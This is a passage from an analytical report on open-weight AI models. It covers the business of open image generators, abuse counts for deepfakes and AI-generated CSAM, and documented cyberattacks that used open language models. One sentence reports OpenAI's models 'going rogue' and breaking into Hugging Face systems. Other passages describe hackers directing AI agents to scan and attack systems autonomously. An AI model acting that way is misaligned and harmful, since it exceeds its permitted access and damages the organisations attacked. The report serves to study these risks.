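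Stability AI then began to hold models back. Artificial Analysis lists public weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, but none for Stable Diffusion 1.6 (November 2023) or Stable Diffusion 3 Large (February 2024). In June 2024 the company published the smaller Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which would win about 34% of votes against Large. Mostaque, the company's founder, had left by then. According to Latent Space's *A Technical History of Generative Media*, the team that later formed Black Forest Labs had also left.

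That same month a group of investors that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, rescued the company. In July it introduced a licence that is free for individuals and small businesses but requires companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to pay. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large came out under these terms in October 2024. Its weights are public, and voters rate it level with 3 Large, whose weights the company withheld.

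Stability AI introduced the new licence just as it lost its lead among open models. Its former researchers had published FLUX.1 dev two months before Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the two models have nearly the same rating. Black Forest Labs charges $25 per thousand pictures for FLUX.1 dev, while Stability AI charges $65 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The September 2026 ranking includes no newer model from Stability AI.

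The company raised another $76 million in August 2026, for a total of $232 million, according to gen-ai.news' *Stability AI, maker of image generator Stable Diffusion, raises $76 million* (2026). Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter. Stability AI's record does not prove that open release cannot make money, though people often cite it as proof. The company combined a licence that brought in no money with a research budget far beyond its income, and it lost its founder and its best-known researchers within a few months. A better-run company might have taken longer to fail with the same licence, and might have survived with a different one.

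### Selling a better model beside a free one

Black Forest Labs gave each of the three versions of its first model, FLUX.1, a different licence, according to Latent Space. Schnell is a fast, lower-quality version that makes a picture in four steps, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use or sell it. Dev is better, and people can download it, but its licence is non-commercial and involves sharing revenue. Pro, the best version, stays private, and a host that wants to offer it has to reach an agreement with the company.

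Under this arrangement hobbyists still get a good model, and the adapters and tools they make for it also help paying customers. A business that builds a product on dev has to pay the developer. This is the main difference from Stable Diffusion's first licence, under which the most successful commercial users had no reason to contact the developer.

Several image companies now publish a small or older model and charge for a better one. The prices below are what each developer charges for 1,000 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, as Artificial Analysis listed them on 29 September 2026.

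| Developer | Downloadable model | Price | Closed model | Price | Votes for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 dev, November 2025 | $12 | FLUX.2 max, December 2025 | $70 | 53% |
| HiDream | HiDream-O1-Image, May 2026 | $40 | HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, June 2026 | $80 | 56% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image-2.1, September 2026 | None listed | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, July 2026 | $40 | 58% |

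In each case the closed model is better by a margin many users would hardly notice. FLUX.2 pro, another closed version, costs $30 and has almost exactly the same rating as dev. So customers who pay more are presumably also paying for speed, editing features, support or commercial rights.

Ideogram, a company known for pictures that contain text, published the weights of Ideogram 4.0 in June 2026. By October, Black Forest Labs was listing Ideogram 4.0's successor, Ideogram V4.5, as a closed model. Black Forest Labs followed the same pattern with FLUX 3 Image Klein, a small model that shares its core capabilities with the larger FLUX 3 Image. It published Klein under its own "FLUX Kommunity License" and offers to customise it for teams that need faster results.

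Alibaba's releases show how this strategy affects the lag between open and closed models. It published the weights of Qwen-Image in August 2025 and of Qwen-Image-Max in December, then kept several newer models private. In September 2026 it released Qwen-Image-2.1, which voters rated level with Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, a closed model from April that Alibaba sells for $75 per thousand pictures. By then, Alibaba had moved its paying customers to version 3.0.

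Alibaba gave away an older image model and kept the better Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro to sell. If it had published Pro instead, the gap between the best open and the best closed image model in September would have been 107 points rather than 160, so about a third of the gap came from one company's decision about what to sell. Gil expected open models to trail because developers could not afford the latest generation, but Alibaba had already paid for its better model.

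### What Black Forest Labs can earn

Investors have backed the strategy, giving Black Forest Labs more than $450 million since August 2024, including $300 million in a December 2025 round that valued it at $3.25 billion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The company names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms that build on its models. Funding is a poor measure of revenue, but the company's prices give some idea of how much it needs to sell.

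Black Forest Labs charges from about $9 per thousand pictures for FLUX 3 Image Klein. Nvidia measured 0.55 seconds per picture on its GB300 chip. Even if that chip cost $10 an hour to rent, the computation for a thousand pictures would cost

$$1000 \times \frac{0.55}{3600} \times 10 \approx 1.5 \text{ dollars}$$

which leaves about $7.50 if the servers are always busy. At that margin, 84 million pictures would pay for a training run as cheap as Z-Image's. But the company has about 100 employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, it needs to sell two billion pictures a year just to pay them.

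Black Forest Labs reported in a case study, cited by movetheneedle.news, that customers of Envato, a site for designers, had made more than 51 million pictures with FLUX. At FLUX.2 pro's list price of $30 per thousand pictures, those would have brought in about $1.5 million, though large customers probably negotiate lower prices. An image developer therefore needs to sell either an enormous number of pictures or something more profitable.

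One option is to sell products for particular industries. In December 2026, Black Forest Labs' *Fashion production enters its next generation* announced TEXTUR 1, a system built with Graswald AI that produces pictures of fashion models wearing a brand's clothes. Gil had expected this kind of specialization, writing that image generators would compete more on special data and particular uses, such as a closed tool for graphic design, than on the scale of their training.

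The company also has political reasons to defend open release, since rules against publishing weights would take away the free models that bring in its customers. Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Robin Rombach, urged governments at a G7 meeting in June to make open and responsible development the norm.

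### Hosts and the price of a picture

Companies that run other people's models have done at least as well as the developers. Fal, which hosts image and video models, raised $1.3 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $16 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *AI inference startup Fal doubles its valuation to $16B as demand surges* (2026). That is about five times Black Forest Labs' valuation eleven months earlier. FLUX.1 contributed much to Fal's early growth. Latent Space reports that it raised Fal's revenue, presumably measured at an annual rate, from $2 million to $10 million in a month and then to $20 million.

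Fal also hosts closed models and video, so its valuation reflects more than the value of open image models. Still, it suggests that cheap home hardware is less of a threat to hosts than one would expect. A business with changing demand may prefer to pay per picture instead of buying graphics cards that sit idle at night. It can also rent a server only when it needs one, but yjernite points out in *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* that users who run a model themselves do not benefit from economies of scale the way a large provider does.

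Open weights also let hosts improve a model and undercut its developer. Ideogram charges $100 per thousand pictures for Ideogram 4.0 at its higher-quality setting. Pruna AI, which specialises in making models run faster, sells a version called P-Image-Ideogram for $15, and Ideogram's own version would win only 52% of votes against it. Fal's fastest version costs $7.50. Whether Ideogram gets part of that money depends on its agreements with these companies. A developer without such agreements would be in the position Stability AI was in with its first licence.

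The list prices for the whole market are less favourable to open models than their reputation suggests.

| Model | Weights | Rating | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | Closed | 1,195 | $210.70 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | Closed | 1,148 | $38.90 |
| Muse Image (Meta) | Closed | 1,112 | $10 |
| Ideogram 4.0, higher quality | Open | 1,011 | $100 |
| FLUX.2 dev (Black Forest Labs) | Open | 1,000 | $12 |
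| FLUX.2 dev Flash (Fal) | Open | 984 | $5 |
| FLUX.1 schnell (Black Forest Labs) | Open | 803 | $3 |

FLUX.2 dev costs about an eighteenth as much as OpenAI's best model, which is a good reason for a shop with thousands of products to use it. But Meta's closed Muse Image is even cheaper and would win about 66% of votes against FLUX.2 dev. Among the fifty highest-rated models, the median price is about $40 for closed models and $25 for open ones, though only six of the nine open models have a listed price. Someone who cares only about the price of a hosted picture has no strong reason to insist on open weights. Their remaining advantages are privacy, adaptation and the freedom to keep using a model after its developer has moved on.

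Meta can afford to charge $10 because its income comes from advertising. A specialist such as Black Forest Labs may find it harder to survive competition from Meta than from OpenAI, because Meta takes away the specialist's price advantage without giving customers worse pictures.

Shares of use are harder to establish than prices. By Black Forest Labs' own count, FLUX made roughly a quarter of the pictures generated on Envato. That figure covers only one site and may include the closed versions of FLUX, so the share of open models could be much smaller. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because they leave out everyone who uses an open model through a host and include many people who download a model and never use it.

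### Why large companies pay for open models

Language model developers that depend on their models for income have so far lost money. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that publish weights, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and before listing each disclosed losses several times its revenue. Relative to revenue, those losses were larger than OpenAI's in 2025, and neither company can raise nearly as much money as OpenAI. They also compete with hosting companies that can sell access to the same models without having paid to develop them.

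Moonshot briefly avoided this problem by offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for twelve days before publishing the weights, so customers who wanted the newest model during that time had to buy it from Moonshot. DeepSeek depends less on sales because High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, paid for its research.

Larger companies can profit from an open model without selling it. In his open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta released Llama openly. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed system. If outsiders improved Llama, Meta could use the improvements in its own products.

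Gil asked in 2023 whether Nvidia or Amazon might become such a backer, because both would benefit if more people used language models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Amazon rents out servers. By late 2026 both had published models. Amazon released its first, Ergo, in early December. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so it presumably gains when companies that build on Qwen need somewhere to run it.

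Large companies have also become important in image generation, where Gil thought their help would be less necessary. In September, nine of the fifty highest-rated image generators had public weights, and Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia made four of those nine. Small companies can still train a competitive image model, but they now compete with large companies that give models away for other reasons.

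Many other people have an interest in open models. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that academics, himself included, support open models because their research depends on them. He also mentions an Nvidia manifesto for open source. These interests help predict who will keep paying for open models, though they don't make the arguments for openness wrong. Nvidia's motive should last as long as customers of many different AI companies need its chips. An AI company that publishes weights to attract attention has less reason to continue once it has enough customers.

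Meta and Alibaba have already begun to keep some models closed. Meta's Muse Image is closed, although the company became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models. Alibaba launched its flagship language model Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also withheld the weights of Qwen-Image-3.0 four months earlier. Large backers, the exception Gil allowed for, have kept open language models close to the leaders, but a backer can change its mind with any release. People who built on Qwen can keep the versions they have, but for newer open models they depend on Alibaba or a competitor deciding to release them.

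## Counting sexual-image abuse that uses open image generators

Casper and colleagues warned in 2022 that open image generators would make it easy to produce sexual pictures of real people, but they could not say how many people this had harmed. Researchers call such pictures non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when the person shown did not agree to them. Sexual pictures of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and British law forbids them whether they are photographs or computer-generated.

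Several organisations now publish counts, some of downloadable models and others of pictures, hotline reports or survey answers. Few of them can tell which model somebody used. A count that does not identify the model can still measure harm, but it is weak evidence about open release.

### Variants of real people on Civitai

The most detailed count of models comes from Civitai, where people share adapted versions, or variants, of open image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Four fifths of the variants were LoRA adapters.

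The researchers checked how the tag was used and found that nearly all these variants were meant to produce photographic likenesses and usually carried the person's name. They therefore counted every tagged variant as a deepfake model, one that makes realistic fakes of an identifiable person. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so their evidence is names, tags, descriptions and usage figures. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google sells closed image generators, but the data came from the two sites' public interfaces.

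Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the 34,439 variants (14.5%) "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). These numbers probably understate the demand for sexual pictures, because Civitai prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and an honest tag could have drawn attention to the file. But "sexy" could also describe an ordinary glamour portrait, so the tags are not enough to determine how many variants people used for NCII.

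"Celebrity" was also a loose label. Uploaders had linked 1,165 of the variants to Instagram, 504 to YouTube, 317 to Twitch and 287 to TikTok. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

A small group of people did much of the uploading. The variants came from 2,804 accounts, half of which posted only one variant, while one account posted 975. Money was probably not the main motive, since tips for all the variants totaled about $1,500.

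Downloads were spread more widely. The hundred most popular variants had about 14,300 downloads each, but together they accounted for less than a tenth of all downloads. The rest averaged about 390. Of the top hundred, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

Uploads were also accelerating. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new variants in December 2024, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month over the whole period. The number had jumped in August, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. These figures predate Civitai's change to its rules on real people.

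### Comparing FLUX with Stable Diffusion

In a second count, Hawkins and colleagues measured how often people adapted particular models for this purpose. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They dropped copies and rarely used files, and on Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters, which left 15,349 variants.

They then labelled each variant by hand from its name and description. A variant counted as a deepfake model if it targeted a real person, including an actor identified only by a famous role. It counted as sexual if its name advertised sexual content. A variant could have both labels. For the deepfake models, they also recorded the subject's apparent gender, judging by the name.

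| | Hugging Face | Civitai | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 | 10,991 |
| Of these, depicting real people | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) | 810 (7%) |
| FLUX variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 | 4,358 |
| Of these, depicting real people | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) | 1,271 (29%) |

Women were the subjects of 96% of the deepfake models. The share of variants depicting real people was four times as high for FLUX as for Stable Diffusion, and the mix of websites explains hardly any of the difference. Stable Diffusion's share was 7%, and it would have been 8% if its variants had been split between the two sites in the same proportions as FLUX's.

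The search terms are a bigger problem. Uploaders usually name these files after the person, and a search for "SD" misses any file titled with only a name. On Civitai, the second count found 1,884 variants of real people, at most about 5% of the number with the "Celebrity" tag. When FLUX was new, uploaders presumably had a reason to put its name in the title, because a FLUX adapter doesn't work with the older models that most users had. If so, the search caught a larger share of the FLUX deepfakes, and the true gap is smaller than fourfold.

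The trend within FLUX is more reliable because the same search terms apply throughout. The share of new FLUX adapters on Civitai that depicted real people rose between August and December 2024, when it reached 44.3%. People evidently took up a better open model for this purpose within months. Deepfake models made up 21% of downloads of the FLUX adapters examined on Civitai, compared with 8.5% for Stable Diffusion.

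Only 257 variants had both labels, usually because the person depicted works in pornography. These people may well be victims too, because agreeing to appear in a film does not mean agreeing to a model that can place their likeness in any scene. A separate group of variants is advertised for making sexual pictures of no particular person. Sexual variants, most of them of this type, made up 4% of the Stable Diffusion files and 5% of the FLUX files, but 9% and 13% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Pornography of invented adults is not NCII, and counting it as such would greatly exaggerate the abuse.

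### What downloads leave out

A download shows only that somebody obtained a file. That person may never have opened it, or may have made a few harmless portraits or thousands of sexual pictures. The 14.9 million downloads would have produced about 1.5 million sexual pictures if one download in a hundred led to ten, and 149 million if one in ten led to a hundred. Nobody has data that could rule out either figure, because users make the pictures on their own computers.

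The number of people involved is just as uncertain, because one user can download many variants, or the same variant several times, and can share a file without the website recording it. Download figures from Civitai and Hugging Face also cannot be added together, because Civitai reports downloads over a file's lifetime and Hugging Face reports only those from the past month.

Private sharing makes any public count too low, probably most of all for the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues found no variant on either site designed to make photographic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for CSAM. But *Harm without limits* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), reports that analysts found 202 models for producing CSAM on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. Some of them depicted identified victims. The IWF is a British organisation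 with legal permission to view and assess CSAM so that it can have it removed.

The remaining gap is consent, where the evidence is stronger. None of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the subject's consent. A few people may have agreed privately or uploaded models of themselves, but it is very unlikely that thousands of actors and musicians did. The study establishes that people adapted open image generators on a large scale to depict real women without their permission. It identifies the base models very well but does not measure how much sexual imagery resulted.

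### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF counts individual images and videos. Its analysts search the web and follow up reports from the public, then decide whether each file is criminal under British law. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts assessed 15,036 realistic AI-generated images and videos as criminal over 2024 and 2025: 8,029 in 2025 and, by subtraction, 7,007 in 2024.

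| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Not given |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | Not given |

The size and direction of the change from 2024 to 2025 depend on what is counted. Reports rose by 154%, but the total number of files rose by only about 15%, because the average report contained 16 files instead of 36. The number of still images fell by about a third, while the number of videos increased more than 260-fold.

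The most recent headline has the same problem. In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found more AI images in half a year than in all of 2025. The bdnews24 report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the figure as 6,310, up 40%. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) adds that this figure covers only still images, so it should not be compared with the 8,029 files of 2025.

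The announcement is correct, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The figure for the first half of 2026 is still below the total for 2024. If the second half brings as many images, the year's total will be about 80% higher than in 2024, a serious increase over two years. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 4,512 instead of 4,586, which hardly changes the result.

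AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Image counts don't show how many children are depicted, because some creators make large sets of the same child. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images that year, which is close to the proportion of women among the subjects of Civitai's most popular deepfake models. The two counts used such different methods that this similarity is unlikely to be chance.

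IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in its most serious category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Many files are realistic enough to pass for photographs. Stanford Internet Observatory's 2023 study with the child-safety group Thorn, *Generative ML and CSAM*, had predicted that such pictures would be common very soon.

These totals combine pictures made with open models and pictures from commercial undressing services and closed chatbots. IWF publishes no breakdown by model. A file sometimes contains data about the software that made it, but users can remove that data.

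IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders", who can run them privately and without moderation. It bases this on what its analysts see in offenders' forums. The claim is credible because the analysts read these discussions daily, but forum members care unusually strongly about anonymity. People who use a commercial app at school are unlikely to discuss it in these forums, so open models probably look more dominant there than they are in abuse overall.

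### Open models in abusive videos

The timing of the increase in videos also points towards open models. The Japan Times reported that IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two a year earlier. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about 11 for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025. IWF said that far more open-source video models became available in 2025 and that this may have contributed to the increase. It also warned that its totals depend on where its analysts look. Its analysts have the impression that offenders moved from still images to video, which would fit the fall in still images, but IWF does not record data on this.

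Research on NCII has also identified the models involved. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of open-weight models were becoming the main tools for sexual video. It compares this with 2022, when a few image generators that could make realistic sexual pictures shaped misuse of the technology. The comparison suggests that abuse depends on what particular models can do, so a single model without effective limits can contribute more to it than dozens of models that have them.

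*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, found that one open video model accounted for 61.0% of the fake sexual videos of celebrities there and 70.7% of those of other people. For still images, the choice of model depended more on the target, and Stable Diffusion XL was more common in pictures of celebrities than in those of other people.

Makers of still images often used a variant trained on a particular person, and Hawkins and colleagues were able to count these variants. Makers of videos have much less need for them, so a fall in the number of variants on public websites could mean either that abuse had declined or that people had moved to video.

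The percentages from 4chan are the best direct evidence that an open model dominates one type of abuse. However, they come from a single forum and do not measure the number of videos or victims. Users of a site known for weak moderation may also use different tools than people who make such pictures in a school or workplace.

### Why hotline reports rose to 1.5 million

The largest numbers in this debate come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, whose CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these reports measured abuse, abuse would have increased more than 300-fold in two years.

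The number of reports depends on more than the amount of abuse:

$$\text{reports} = \text{abusive files} \times \text{share found} \times \text{reports per file found}$$

If a company improves its scanning to find 20% of the abusive files on its service instead of 5%, its reports will quadruple even when its users behave as before. Reports also multiply if a company files one for every copy it finds of the same picture. Better detection is good for children, but it makes a rise in reports hard to interpret.

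In 2025 the main cause was bulk reporting by Amazon, whose AI services sent more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC explained that these reports concerned possible CSAM in AI training data. They contained no information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that all of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of the year were about known pictures of real victims. Amazon had found the pictures by comparing its training data with a database, and none of them was AI-generated.

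Months of alarm about AI-generated CSAM had thus relied on a figure that mostly counted something else. The reporting form helps explain the confusion. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the form has one box for "Generative AI", which a company may tick for a new AI-generated picture, an old photograph in a training set or a text request. Companies also tend to over-report, because missing something can lead to criminal penalties and damage their reputation.

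Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, which is still six times the total for 2024. These remaining reports also cover different kinds of cases. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, a report counts as AI-related if AI had any connection with the exploitation, including through chats. More than 12,000 of the remaining reports concerned CSAM that other companies had found in training data, and more than 30,000 concerned users who had tried to generate CSAM.

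Just over 7,000 reports, about 0.5% of the headline figure, involved users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, which is the category closest to what most readers would expect the figure to count. These reports do not show which models people used. They probably miss most use of open models, because a company can report what happens on its own service but cannot see what someone does with downloaded weights at home. The number of reports could therefore rise because of closed services alone, or stay flat while abuse of open models grows.

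### Abuse images in the training data

Amazon's discovery raises the question of what image generators were trained on. Outsiders could check this for Stable Diffusion because its developers had used parts of LAION-5B, a public list of images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched that list for known abuse images.

Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from a picture that can be used to identify it. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match a picture after small changes such as resizing. Notebookcheck reported that Thiel first filtered the list with LAION's classifiers for unsafe content. He then compared the pictures' hashes with those of known CSAM, and also used classifiers and a search for similar pictures to find new candidates. His team did not look at the abuse images. According to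 Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outsiders confirmed about a third of them. LAION-5B had more than 5.8 billion entries, according to Notebookcheck, so about one in 1.8 million was suspect. The true number may be higher, because the filter may have missed some pictures and hash matching finds only those already in a database.

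Each of these pictures records the abuse of a real child, which is reason enough to remove it, even though they make up only one in 1.8 million entries on the list. It is much less certain that they affected what Stable Diffusion could generate. The developers used only parts of the list, so some of these pictures may not have been used in training, and the audit did not test any model's output. IWF notes that a generator can also combine concepts it learned from separate pictures, so cleaning the list would not necessarily stop it from producing CSAM.

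LAION took the list offline after the audit and later published a cleaned version, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. The list contains links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Anyone who had copied the old version could keep it, and models already trained on it did not change.

Amazon reported finding the same kind of material in its private training data, which makes it difficult to use the audit, as some do, as an argument against open image models in particular. Amazon said the pictures came from external sources and that it could give no further details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Outsiders could check LAION's list themselves, but they have only Amazon's word about its data. In LAION's case, openness about data, which most open-weight models lack, helped researchers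 find a problem and get part of it fixed.

### What young people report

A good survey could measure how many people have had their likeness used, which none of the other counts measures. The most often quoted survey figures do not measure this either, because the questions are about something else.

In their introduction, Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. They don't give the sample size or exact wording. The figure can show how many students know that this happens, but it is almost no use for estimating how often it happens, because many students can hear about the same case. If 15 out of 100 schools with 1,000 students each had one victim each, and everyone at those 15 schools heard about it, 15% of all the students would answer yes, although only 15 out of 100,000 had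 been victims.

They also cite a British figure, again without giving the sample or the question, that 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. Internet Matters, the organisation behind the figure, estimated in its own headline that half a million teenagers had "encountered" one. A teenager can encounter a deepfake without being its victim, for example by seeing a fake picture of a singer online.

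Other surveys measure worry. IWF quotes a 2024 Girlguiding survey in which 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to make fake images of them or impersonate them online. That question combines two fears, and perhaps only one involves sexual pictures. In 2026 the UK Safer Internet Centre found that 60% of young people worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. Such widespread fear is itself a harm, since it can lead girls to stop posting photographs or distrust their classmates, but these surveys don't count victims.

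Reports from children come closer. In Britain, anyone under 18 can use Report Remove to get sexual pictures of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports in which the child believed the picture was fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These cases involve real victims who asked for help. But the count includes pictures altered with any kind of image editing, and it leaves out children who never learned of the picture, did not know about the service or were too ashamed to use it. Publicity about the service could also raise the number.

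Police cases show that the numbers in a single place can be much larger. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of deepfakes of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, according to IWF. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

None of these figures shows which model made the pictures. A better survey could reasonably estimate how many people know they are victims by asking a large random sample whether anyone had made a sexual AI picture of them. It still could not show how many of the pictures came from open models, because a girl who finds a fake picture of herself on a classmate's phone usually cannot tell what software made it.

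## Weighing the evidence of misuse of open language models

Casper and colleagues predicted that the harm they saw from open image generators would recur in other kinds of AI. With open language models, the main worries are cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, help with biological weapons, and abusive text. The evidence comes from incidents in which somebody used a model to do harm, from controlled tests of what models can do, and from forecasts. A strong test result is a reason to expect incidents, but it doesn't show that any have happened.

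Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to review existing research for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under a mandate from the nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain. The report came out in February, before the strongest open models of 2026 and most of the incidents below. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, its main finding on open models was that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

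### Cyberattacks that involved open models

The most detailed public cases of misuse are cyberattacks. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected DeepSeek to a program called Hermes Agent and directed it over Telegram. The model searched for vulnerable systems, found attack code and launched attacks without a person approving each step. Security settings on the targets stopped the fully automated attacks, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on eleven more.

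Attackers in an espionage campaign that researchers discovered in June used both an open model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, and a closed one, Anthropic's Claude Code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial* (2026) reported that the attackers used them to find ways past defences, rework attack code and produce phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

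In two ransomware cases, it is unclear whether the attackers used open or closed models. Ransomware gangs steal or lock a victim's files and demand payment, often through partners called affiliates who carry out the break-ins. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described affiliates who used "commercial models" through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, both open and closed. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) described another affiliate's AI agent. Both operations used OpenCode, open-source software for connecting a model to tools. Because OpenCode also works with closed models, a headline about an "open-source AI agent" is not evidence that anyone used an open model.

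Leaked chats from a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen show more ordinary use. According to KELA (2026), a security company, members discussed using Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and uncensored models for coding and technical questions. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* called this one of the clearer documented cases of a ransomware crew using language models in its daily work.

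| Case | Model | Result | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker, July 2026 | DeepSeek (open); brief trials of closed tools | Automated attacks failed; manual ones hit 14 organisations | The hacker's mistake |
| Espionage campaign, June 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-pro (open) and Claude Code (closed) | Breaches of Thai and Afghan government systems | Servers holding the attackers' logs |
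| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates, October 2026 | Hosted models, type unclear | An estimated 62 organisations targeted | An exposed directory |
| Rhysida affiliate, November 2026 | Unclear | Data stolen in several countries | An exposed server |
| The Gentlemen's chats, 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and others (mostly open) | A control panel built in three days, with manual corrections | A leak |

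Even where the model has open weights, the open weights may not have mattered to the attacker. DeepSeek and Zhipu also offer their models as online services, and The Gentlemen's chats mention Zhipu's chat website. An attacker who uses such a service leaves records with the company, which can close the account, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

The most alarming figure comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, which told Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and developing malicious software (*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). TeamT5 could not always identify the model, though it said DeepSeek was popular with hackers in China. The timing fits the idea that AI helped, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders.

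Closed models have also caused incidents. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. A month earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be used for hacking. Those discussions are weaker evidence of misuse than an attack would be, because they show only interest.

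### How far open models trail in hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. It also placed them in simulated company networks and measured how far they could carry an attack on their own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), mainly from tests on known software flaws and hacking puzzles.

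On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, based on an index of cyber capability. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A separate study, summarised by 4o4-ai, measured tasks by how long they take human experts and found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

| Assessment | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
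|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Exploiting known flaws, hacking puzzles | about 4 months |
| Study summarised by 4o4-ai, 2026 | GLM-5 | Tasks timed against human experts | 5.7 months |
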